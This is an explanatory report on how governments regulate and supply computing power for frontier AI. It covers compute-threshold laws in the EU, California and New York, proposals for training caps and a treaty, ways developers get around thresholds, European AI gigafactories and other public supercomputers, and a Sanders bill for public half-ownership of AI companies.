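The EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk." The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers just as capable. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but developers don't need the Commission's approval to start a training run.

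California's law demands less, requiring every developer above the threshold to publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not prescribe any particular test. The attorney general can penalize a large developer for skipping a test it promised to run, but not for promising only an easy test. The fine for one violation amounts to at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

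The legislatures of California and New York both passed stricter bills first. California's legislature approved SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin 2025). New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have forbidden companies to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced much of the bill with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). New York's law adds an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further reporting rules. Large developers must also tell that office who their main owners are, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

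A developer can't avoid these laws just by training somewhere else. The RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a company would also have to give up its customers there to avoid the law. Relocation is therefore less of a problem for these laws than for a local ban on data centers.

### Four strengths of rule

Rules that use a compute threshold differ in how much they let a government do:

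- Reporting tells the government and sometimes the public what a developer is training and what went wrong. The EU and California require it now, and New York will from January.
- Required tests oblige a developer to look for dangerous abilities. The EU requires them, but the developer can run them itself. Testing by outsiders that the state chooses is still a proposal in the United States.
- Permission makes training illegal until an official approves it. No law in the EU or the United States requires this for large training runs. Most current proposals would instead let officials block or suspend a run that is otherwise legal.
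- A cap forbids training above a certain size, or limits how much compute a company may spend on developing AI. It exists only in proposals.

When an agency is slow or short of staff, developers have to wait under a licensing system, but they can go ahead with training if the agency only has the power to block it.

### Amodei's outline and the power to block training

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed five principles for a federal law on November 30, 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

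1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public."
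3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement.
5. The law would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

For the fourth principle, Amodei suggests a waiting period before developers may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone therefore risks falling behind, which supports his argument that voluntary measures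 aren't enough. He wants to slow the race, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

A draft bill that Anthropic had privately shown to members of Congress was much weaker. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would have let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California calls catastrophic. Imminent harm would be hard to show for a model still in training. After Politico published details in October, safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's November outline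 covers training and drops the word "imminent," but it is an essay, and the government's actual power would depend on the wording of a bill.

On December 7, California legislators introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would create a similar power. It would let the state's Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The state would also assign evaluators to oversee the large developers. The bill would lower California's threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026).

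### Two proposals for a cap

SB 27, which another California legislator introduced on the same day, would limit the share of a very large developer's computing power that can be used for frontier AI research, including training. It would also set a waiting period like Amodei's. The bill leaves the limit and the length of the waiting period blank for now.

A limit on the share of computing power used for research works differently from a limit on the amount. Suppose a developer has a million chips and uses 600,000 for research and the rest to serve customers. It could meet a 40 percent cap by moving 200,000 chips out of research, or by keeping all 600,000 there and adding 500,000 chips for customers. The second option would be difficult while chips are scarce, so the cap would slow research at first and less so as supply grew.

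In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) hope the bill could gain about a year for safety research and international negotiations, though they call that optimistic. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they list serious weaknesses. Developers could choose how to measure their own compute, and no independent party would have to verify their reports until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap begins. The planned start on April 1, 2027, is also ambitious, because California laws normally take effect the following January unless two thirds of each house vote to treat them as urgent.

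A third bill would put a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility.

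The limit of 16 chips follows from the cap. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about two and a half years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster could not exceed the cap quickly. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, because such research would let people build more capable models without exceeding the cap.

The treaty's limit is well below the size of training runs that companies have already completed. DeepSeek's V3 used more than three times the proposed limit in 2024, and Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times the limit. Companies could keep running existing models, but they couldn't train new ones of that size. Both governments would also have to let foreigners check their chips, and checking the chips' location alone would not reveal what they were computing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a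 treaty doesn't exist yet.

### Ways around a threshold

Better algorithms are the most obvious difficulty. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. SB 27 would exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think progress is now fast enough that a new model below that threshold could outperform the older, larger models the bill would still let developers use for research, so they expect companies to use exempt models to get around the waiting period.

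Developers also spend a growing share of their compute after the first stage of training. They improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from its successes. California's law counts the compute used for this and any other fine-tuning, but not the compute a model uses to answer questions, although a model can often solve harder problems by working on them for longer. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than the weaker GPT-4.5. Total training compute is therefore an unreliable guide to which of two models is more capable.

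A third way around the threshold is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its large R1 model, to train a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests. Nearly all of its training compute came from Alibaba's original run, which used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula above. A law based only on this model's size would not cover it, even though its new abilities came from a much larger system.

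Legislators can revise a threshold, but whether they should raise or lower it depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch a fixed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, has to fall as algorithms improve. One meant to cover only the leading developers has to rise as computing gets cheaper, or it will eventually apply to university laboratories. A single threshold therefore can't serve both purposes for long. California's act says that it targets the frontier and acknowledges that smaller models may need a separate law later.

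Another reply is to regulate companies by how much they spend. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should apply to developers that spend a great deal on AI research, for example $1 billion a year, whatever the size of any single model. Accountants already measure spending, and splitting a project into many small training runs doesn't reduce the total. SB 27 uses a $1 billion threshold but, according to Lifland and colleagues, counts only spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings back much of the loophole a spending test should close.

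A spending test would still miss a small company that distills a dangerous model cheaply. In that case, duties on the developer of the larger model probably matter more, since that developer can detect and cut off customers who collect the model's answers in bulk. Compute thresholds are useful mainly as a simple first filter, because a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, when there is no model to test yet.

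### Rules that protect incumbents

Licensing can also protect established companies from competition. From 1935, for example, American trucking companies needed a federal license. Existing firms got theirs almost automatically and could object when a newcomer applied. After Congress loosened the rules in 1980, the number of licensed carriers more than doubled within a decade, which suggests that the old system had kept many competitors out.

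An agency that approved training runs would face similar pressure, because the companies it regulated would have most of the expertise it needed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, drew on a small pool of experts. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California office that receives incident reports. None of this shows that the report is biased, but an AI regulator would have to hire from the same pool.

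Anthropic's draft bill would have let AI companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have had a reason to be lenient. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

Mowshowitz rejects the charge that the California bills are regulatory capture, because their main restrictions apply only to frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is convincing for reporting and testing, since a startup below the revenue threshold avoids the most expensive duties. It is less convincing for SB 27's cap. If every large developer may use the same share of its chips for research, the company with the most chips keeps its lead, and a growing challenger hits the cap just as it becomes a serious competitor. Stricter rules therefore carry a greater risk of capture, and the risk is greatest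 when officials decide case by case who may train.

### Who can change or challenge a threshold

The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In California, the Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. New York's new office will start sending recommendations in 2028.

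Californians can also propose a state law by petition and pass it by popular vote, so voters could in principle set a compute threshold or require a license. But a compute threshold needs frequent revision, and the legislature can't amend a law that voters passed unless voters approve the change or the law itself allows it. A carefully written initiative would therefore let an agency adjust the threshold.

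Ordinary people have much less influence once a rule is in force. SB 53 lets employees who work on catastrophic risks sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a danger, but only the attorney general can seek fines for violations of its safety and reporting rules. The RAISE Act explicitly gives private citizens no right to sue. Both states elect their attorneys general, so voters can replace one who ignores violations, but only if they know about them. Members of the public can report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but developers' incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The public gets a yearly report with anonymous, combined information.

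SB 53 overrides any rule that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 specifically to make frontier developers manage catastrophic risks. A city council therefore can't require a safety test for models trained at a local data center, though it can still refuse land for the data center itself.

If a government could block training runs, developers could challenge its decisions in court more easily than the public could. A developer could challenge an order to stop because the order would harm it directly. Someone who thought the government should have stopped a dangerous run would have difficulty challenging its failure to act. The US Supreme Court held in 1985 that courts generally can't review a federal agency's decision not to enforce the law. Licensing is better in this respect because an approval is a formal decision that opponents can sometimes challenge in court,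 although they would still have to show that it harmed them.

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept strong rules. In a 2024 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, about eight in ten favored requiring AI programs to pass a government test before use. Respondents first read arguments for and against the idea, so the result is more informative than most. A 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. Neither poll covered whether a company should need permission for a training run of a certain size, and few voters have any reason to prefer a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to one of 10²⁶. Support for a test before release also doesn't necessarily extend to a license that could delay useful products.

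### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Technology companies and the Trump administration argue that different rules in every state would slow American developers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can tell government lawyers to sue a state but can't repeal its law. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each of the administration's attempts since then to override state AI laws, and argues that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

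Congress could override state laws on AI model development. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would do so for three years. In return, the leading developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Newsweek reported in December that nobody had formally introduced the bill.

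The case for a single national rule is reasonable in principle, since the risks of a frontier model cross state borders. But the existing state laws conflict little. California and New York use the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions, and a developer that meets the shorter reporting deadline satisfies both. The conflict would be more serious if California passed SB 27, because one state would then be limiting research by companies that serve the whole country.

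Amodei wants a federal law to set mainly a minimum standard, which states could exceed in most areas. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes a stricter federal law more likely. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation Congress passes. A veto would leave the states' laws in place. As of December 9, 2026, no federal statute overrode SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

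## Publicly owned supercomputers

A government can restrict private companies through compute thresholds and export licenses, but it can also supply computing power itself, or buy it in bulk, and decide who uses it. The European Union co-owns several large supercomputers and is looking for companies to build as many as seven much bigger sites. The United States has run a modest pilot program, and California has ordered a plan for public computing.

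### Four forms of public compute

Public compute is computing capacity that a government funds or owns and that somebody allocates for public purposes. Governments provide it in four ways, which give them different amounts of control:

- A public body can own the machine and decide who gets time on it. Switzerland does this with Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano with about 10,800 Nvidia chips.
- The state can share the cost with others. New York's Empire AI, a consortium of universities, started in 2024 with a promise of up to $275 million from the state and more than $125 million from its members and private donors.
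- A voucher pays part of a user's bill at a private cloud company. Canada's AI Compute Access Fund, with up to C$300 million, works this way for smaller firms. The government chooses whom to help, but the cloud companies keep the machines.
- Companies can donate time on their own hardware. This costs taxpayers little, but the donors can stop whenever they like.

### EuroHPC and its AI Factories

The EU founded the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, in 2018 to buy supercomputers together with European governments, few of which could justify a top machine alone. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU may contribute up to €4.1 billion, and the participating states must at least match what it spends.

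EuroHPC's most powerful machine is JUPITER, which opened in Jülich, Germany, in September 2025. EuroHPC paid half of the €500 million cost, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. Computing time is divided according to funding, so EuroHPC allocates about half of it and German institutions the rest.

Europe also funds 19 "AI Factories" attached to its supercomputers, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026). They offer companies and researchers computing time and staff who help them use it. New supercomputers are coming, including LUMI-AI in Finland. EuroHPC awarded a €387.8 million contract for LUMI-AI in August 2026, according to *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond* (Helenius, 2026).

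Researchers usually apply through calls for proposals, and independent scientists review the applications. In 2025 EuroHPC opened separate routes for companies. Startups can ask for a small trial. A "fast lane" offers up to 50,000 GPU hours, and outside experts score larger requests. Small companies pay nothing. Fifty thousand GPU hours is equivalent to using 100 GPUs for three weeks, which is enough to adapt an existing model but far too little to train a large one from scratch.

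### The gigafactory tender

The planned gigafactories are meant to close that gap. An early call for interest drew 76 proposals from 16 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. Agence Europe reported that 18 member states had signed an agreement to buy computing time together by the time EuroHPC opened the formal tender on July 30, 2026. The signatories include Ireland, whose grid operator has been turning data centers away from Dublin.

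EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) describe two sizes of site and measure both in H100-equivalents:

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum capacity at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum capacity at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site for the opening phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site for the expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
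| Minimum power at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| Deadline for bids | February 4, 2027 | December 3, 2026 |

If all seven sites reach full size, the EU will pay up to €5 billion and the member states at least as much. Together, these contributions make up the €10 billion of public money in the program's advertised €30 billion. Private investors are supposed to provide the other €20 billion. The EU has committed only €1 billion of its share so far, and the remaining €4 billion depends on the EU budget after 2027, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

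The tender has fallen behind schedule. All bids were originally due on November 12, and Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) attributed the first extension, to December 3, to a lack of offers. A lack of offers would be weak evidence of trouble, since the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies tend to submit such bids at the last moment. The second extension, for medium sites only, is more worrying. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), member states needed more time to complete their budgets and commit money, and a site can't get EU support unless governments at least match it.

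At least one serious group, made up of Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton, plans to bid for a gigafactory spread over Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a Swedish site they have yet to choose, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). When it opened the tender, EuroHPC JU (2026) expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and to have the sites running within 18 months, so the first will probably open in the second half of 2028.

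### What Europe gets for its money

The regulation allowed EuroHPC either to pay for part of a gigafactory's hardware and own that part for at least five years, or to promise to buy computing time of equivalent value. The tender uses the second option. Companies will finance, build and own the gigafactories, while the EU and the member states pay for time on them over five years. Governments will spend billions without owning any of the chips, so the arrangement is more like a very large voucher for computing time than a publicly owned supercomputer such as JUPITER.

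The EU's payment can't exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. If a consortium spent €3 billion on equipment, the EU could buy up to €510 million of computing time, and the member states would have to spend at least as much as the EU. If the member states matched an EU payment of €510 million, together they would cover 34 percent of the equipment's cost and get roughly a third of the computing time. The consortium could sell the rest.

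Governments get some control in return. A public body made up of the European Commission and the states that pay for a site must approve major changes to the site's ownership or purpose. It must also approve any access by foreign entities that might threaten EU interests. Public institutions can use the EU's share for free, and so can small companies for their own innovation. The EU can also hold an open competition to give free time to projects that develop frontier models, provided they make the models widely available.

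Other terms weaken this control. The tender allows large American cloud companies to become a gigafactory's main customers and exempts their services from most of the rules meant to keep Europe independent, although the site must still screen their users. Open Future, a think tank that favors public AI, points out that the program should reduce these companies' dominance. But they are also the customers most able to fill a gigafactory. European demand may be too small at first, and leaving half the capacity unused would be a poor use of public money.

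Much of the computing time governments buy won't go to training new models. At first, ready-made services such as hosted models and translation tools will make up half of government purchases at medium sites and 40 percent at large ones. If a European project needs a large block of chips at once for a training run, the operator only has to make its best effort to provide one.

### The American research resource and CalCompute

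The United States has smaller programs with weaker legal foundations. In a 2020 law, Congress ordered a plan for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The resulting task force proposed in January 2023 that the government spend $2.6 billion over six years. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the proposed resource as a shared pool of computers and data that researchers would have reached through a single portal. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, the full $2.6 billion would have paid for a data center of about 87 MW. Congress did not provide the money at the time. The CREATE AI Act, a bill to give the resource a permanent legal basis, expired at the end of 2024 without a floor vote, and its supporters reintroduced it in 2025.

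In January 2024, under President Biden's executive order on AI, the National Science Foundation started a pilot that gives American researchers and teachers access to computing power. The pilot combines time on existing federal supercomputers with donations from companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Applicants submit a short proposal, and the pilot had supported several hundred projects by 2025. The pilot continued after President Trump revoked Biden's order, and in September 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a permanent operations center.

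Donations help universities that can't afford chips, but they are also good marketing, because students learn to use the donor's products. A program that depends on donations will find it awkward to fund research that could embarrass the donors.

California's SB 53, which imposes safety duties on frontier developers, also calls for a plan for a public computing cluster named CalCompute. A 14-member consortium is to design the cluster, preferably within the University of California, and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027, on its likely cost and who should be able to use it. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature sets aside money for it, and building the cluster would require a further decision and far more money.

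### What Switzerland built on Alps

The Swiss model Apertus shows what researchers can do with a public supercomputer. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The training text contained 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40 percent of it was not in English.

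By the standard formula, training the larger version took 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little below the European threshold for systemic risk. Meta had used six times as much for Llama 3.1 405B a year earlier. The Swiss team needed about 6 million GPU hours, which is 120 times the limit of EuroHPC's fast lane.

Apertus is much more open than most models that companies call open. Meta published Llama's weights but not its training data. The Swiss team released Apertus's weights under a license that allows commercial use, along with the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the tools to reconstruct the training data. Outsiders can therefore check what the model learned from, which they can't do with any leading commercial model. The team also excluded content from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if the text had been collected before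 they opted out.

Apertus was well behind commercial models in ability when it came out, so few people will choose it for difficult work. It shows that a public institution can train a useful model under stricter rules than companies follow, but companies don't have to adopt those rules.

### Public capacity compared with OpenAI's

For a sense of the difference in scale, Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's computing power in December 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents. The gigafactory figures below are the tender's minimums, and consortia may build more.

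| Public capacity | H100-equivalents | Relative to OpenAI in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alps, all of it | about 10,800 | 0.6% |
| JUPITER, all of it | about 24,000 | 1.4% |
| Seven gigafactories at opening, from 2028 | 220,000 | 13% |
| Seven gigafactories at full size | 600,000 | 34% |
| Governments' share of those, at 34 percent | 204,000 | 12% |

Meanwhile, OpenAI plans a campus near Savannah that could hold the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, nearly five times as many as all seven full-size gigafactories combined.

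European governments could still train one model big enough to meet the American legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The 34,000 H100-equivalents that they might control at one large gigafactory would perform that many operations in about 43 days at 40 percent of their rated speed. Governments would have to give up all their other uses of the site for those six weeks, and the operator would have to agree to group the chips together.

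### The case for an alternative supplier

Supporters of public compute want to influence AI development without blocking anyone else's projects. A town that bans data centers or a state that caps training runs must overcome opposition from companies with a lot to lose. A public supercomputer needs a budget and a site, and the industry mostly has no reason to oppose it because it can sell the chips for it.

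A public supplier of computing time can change who develops AI and for what purpose. Researchers who use it can study the flaws of a commercial product without asking its maker for access. A government can fund work with little commercial value, such as models for small languages or tests for dangerous abilities, and can demand openness in return. The size of the computer matters less for some of this work. In a few minutes, JUPITER could perform as many operations as it took to train AlphaFold 2, about 3 × 10²¹ by Epoch AI's estimate.

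Franklin Roosevelt wanted public power projects such as the Tennessee Valley Authority to serve as a "yardstick," because people who knew what a public supplier spent to generate electricity could tell whether a private one was overcharging. A public supercomputer could do the same for computing, but only if its operator published its costs. It would do little to lower prices, because public capacity is so small. As long as fabs can't meet demand, each chip a government buys is one somebody else would have bought, so public compute affects what some computing is used for more than the total amount.

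Publicly owned supercomputers can't stop a private company from training a dangerous model, and people who want AI to develop more slowly may oppose them because they add another group of developers. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, considers public compute necessary but not sufficient for democratic control. If a public program only hands out access to closed commercial models, its administrators become the new gatekeepers. Without public compute, only those who own GPUs can properly examine the models whose weights companies publish. Lovén therefore wants programs that tie computing time to open weights, as the EU's competition for frontier models would.

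### Compute as a commons

Some advocates want the people who depend on computing power to run it themselves. They draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize in economics for her work on shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin such a resource unless somebody owned it or the state controlled it. Ostrom found communities that had managed theirs well for centuries, and she identified eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

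1. It is clear what the resource is and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The people who monitor use answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the offense.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government accepts the users' right to organize.
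8. Larger systems consist of smaller self-governing ones.

Garrido-Merchán applies this list to AI and finds that public computing programs typically monitor use well but do poorly on collective choice, the third feature. The gigafactory regulation fits that description. It defines eligible users, gives each government computing time in proportion to its payment, requires a yearly audit of how the EU's time was used, and leaves each country to manage its own share. But the Commission and national governments set the rules, and the researchers and companies that use the machines have no vote.

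Computing power is also easier to fence off than a fishery. Ostrom's theory concerns resources whose users have to cooperate because it is hard to exclude anyone, whereas the owner of a supercomputer can use passwords to keep people out. Garrido-Merchán accepts that this makes compute the hardest part of AI to hold in common. Users of a public machine have little power of their own and can govern it only if the state that pays for it lets them.

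It is also unclear who the community would be. Farmers who share a canal all depend on its water, whereas most taxpayers will never submit a job to JUPITER, even though AI may well affect their work. If the users ran the machine, a few thousand scientists and startups would control something taxpayers had paid for, and they would probably favor their own fields. They might manage it well, but public control would also require seats on the governing body for people who don't use the machine.

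### Dependence, procurement and aging hardware

Europe's public supercomputers depend on American chips. Alps and JUPITER use Nvidia chips, and LUMI-AI will use AMD chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. These letters don't bind the US government, which licenses chip exports. The US diffusion rule of January 2025 would have capped chip imports by most of the EU's eastern members, including Estonia and Latvia, where the Nordic-Baltic group wants to build.

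Advocates reply that a government with its own machines is still less dependent than one that rents from an American cloud company, because installed chips keep working if relations with the United States worsen. The tender also requires bidders to plan for European software within four years of opening and encourages them to add European chips later. The software goal is realistic, but the hardware will take much longer because no European company currently makes a chip that could replace Nvidia's for training large models.

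Buying European carries a different risk. Lovén warns that national AI programs have tended to fall under the influence of a few favored suppliers. *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that LUMI-AI will come from Bull, which the French state owns. Bull's business was part of the French company Atos when it helped build JUPITER. The choice is defensible because Europe has hardly any other company that can build such a machine and would lose the skill if nobody bought from Bull, but a buyer with one domestic supplier can't bargain hard. The regulation also lets equipment suppliers join the consortium that runs a gigafactory, with extra safeguards against conflicts of interest, so the company selling the hardware could help decide what to buy.

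Hardware also ages quickly. Heim and colleagues' estimate of long-run growth in training compute works out to about 4.5 times a year. At that pace, a machine that could train a leading model when it opened could supply only about a twentieth of the compute needed for one two years later. Governments buy slowly. The Commission announced the gigafactories in early 2025, and they will open roughly three and a half years after that.

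Buying computing time avoids some of this problem, because the operator is left with the old chips. When a gigafactory expands, its operator is not allowed to charge governments more than it originally offered for the same amount of computing. But the governments fix a price in advance for five years, and the cost of renting an H100 fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025. If prices fall like that again, the governments will be paying too much by the end of the contract.

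### Who allocates the time

EuroHPC's Governing Board, made up of the Commission and the participating governments, sets the conditions for using the EU's share of a gigafactory, including which projects count as strategic. It must also step in if one type of user gets far too little computing time compared with demand, which protects small companies against large institutes. Demand here means applications, however, and people who want more computing for research on rare diseases, for example, can't apply unless they have their own project.

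Scientific reviewers have good reasons to keep politics out of the choice of individual projects. They can judge whether a team is competent, and a minister might favor friends. They are less suited to deciding how much computing time should go to medicine, defense or commercial chatbots, because that depends on what people want. A parliament could decide this by reserving shares of the time for different purposes and letting the reviewers choose projects within each share.

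The European Parliament has had little chance to do so. It approved the gigafactory proposal with amendments (European Parliament, 2025), but under the treaty articles on joint undertakings it gives only an opinion, and the national governments in the Council adopt the law. Governments have also had a limited role in choosing sites. Before the tender, EuroHPC JU published guidance telling them that they would have no role in evaluating or selecting bids, because paying a company they had picked themselves could count as state aid. Independent experts score the bids, but the Governing Board, where those governments sit, makes the final award.

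California's CalCompute consortium reserves more seats for people who are neither officials nor computing experts than any comparable European or federal body. Of its 14 members, three represent labor organizations and three represent groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists. Legislative leaders appoint these six, and a state official appoints the other eight, who come from universities, national laboratories and the technology field. The six would be a minority, however, and the consortium only makes recommendations.

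European voters have more influence over the money. The €4 billion for expanding the gigafactories depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which needs the European Parliament's consent, so Parliament could demand reserved shares or open models in return for its vote. National parliaments have even more influence, because each country allocates the time it buys. The Finnish parliament, for example, wouldn't need the EU's permission to set aside part of Finland's share for public health or for testing the safety of commercial models.

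## The Sanders bill for half-ownership of AI companies

On June 18, 2026, three months after proposing to halt data center construction, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half-ownership of every large AI company. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would place the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, and a new federal commission would vote them. Sanders wants the public to have a say over what companies such as OpenAI and Google do with their own machines, a say that a public supercomputer, however large, does not give governments.

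In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the public should share the wealth from AI because developers built their models from other people's books, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He wants the public's shares to pay people money and to let the government block harmful decisions. Neither aim requires the other, since nonvoting shares can pay dividends and a veto is useful even in a company that never makes a profit.

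### A tax paid in stock

A company would owe the tax once it took in more than $200 million in a year from AI business, whether or not it made a profit. It would pay by issuing new shares until the Treasury held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury for free. The company would lose no cash, but each existing owner's stake would be halved.

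Sanders calls this a one-time tax, which is true only of the first payment. Whenever the company later issued shares, to raise money or to pay employees, it would have to give the fund the same number again. Without that rule the government's half would shrink with every funding round, but the rule makes selling stock expensive. Suppose a company worth $100 billion sells $10 billion of new shares:

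- With the new money, the company is worth $110 billion.
- The fund still holds half, which is now $55 billion instead of $50 billion.
- The new investors hold $10 billion.
- The earlier private owners are left with $45 billion, although they had $50 billion before.

They have in effect paid the fund $5 billion to raise $10 billion. AI developers need enormous sums for chips and buildings, so they would probably borrow more or build less. This side effect might slow the growth of computing power more than any of the commission's votes.

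AI companies that also run other businesses would have to split within 90 days of the law's enactment. By comparison, AT&T took about two years to break up in the 1980s. Amazon would have to separate its AI data centers from its retail business, and Nvidia its data-center chips from its gaming chips, although the same engineers work on both. An AI company also couldn't be "held by any entity" engaged in another business. The bill doesn't define "held," so the rule could force Microsoft to give up its shares in OpenAI, and perhaps keep ordinary investment funds from owning AI stock.

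### Which companies count as AI businesses
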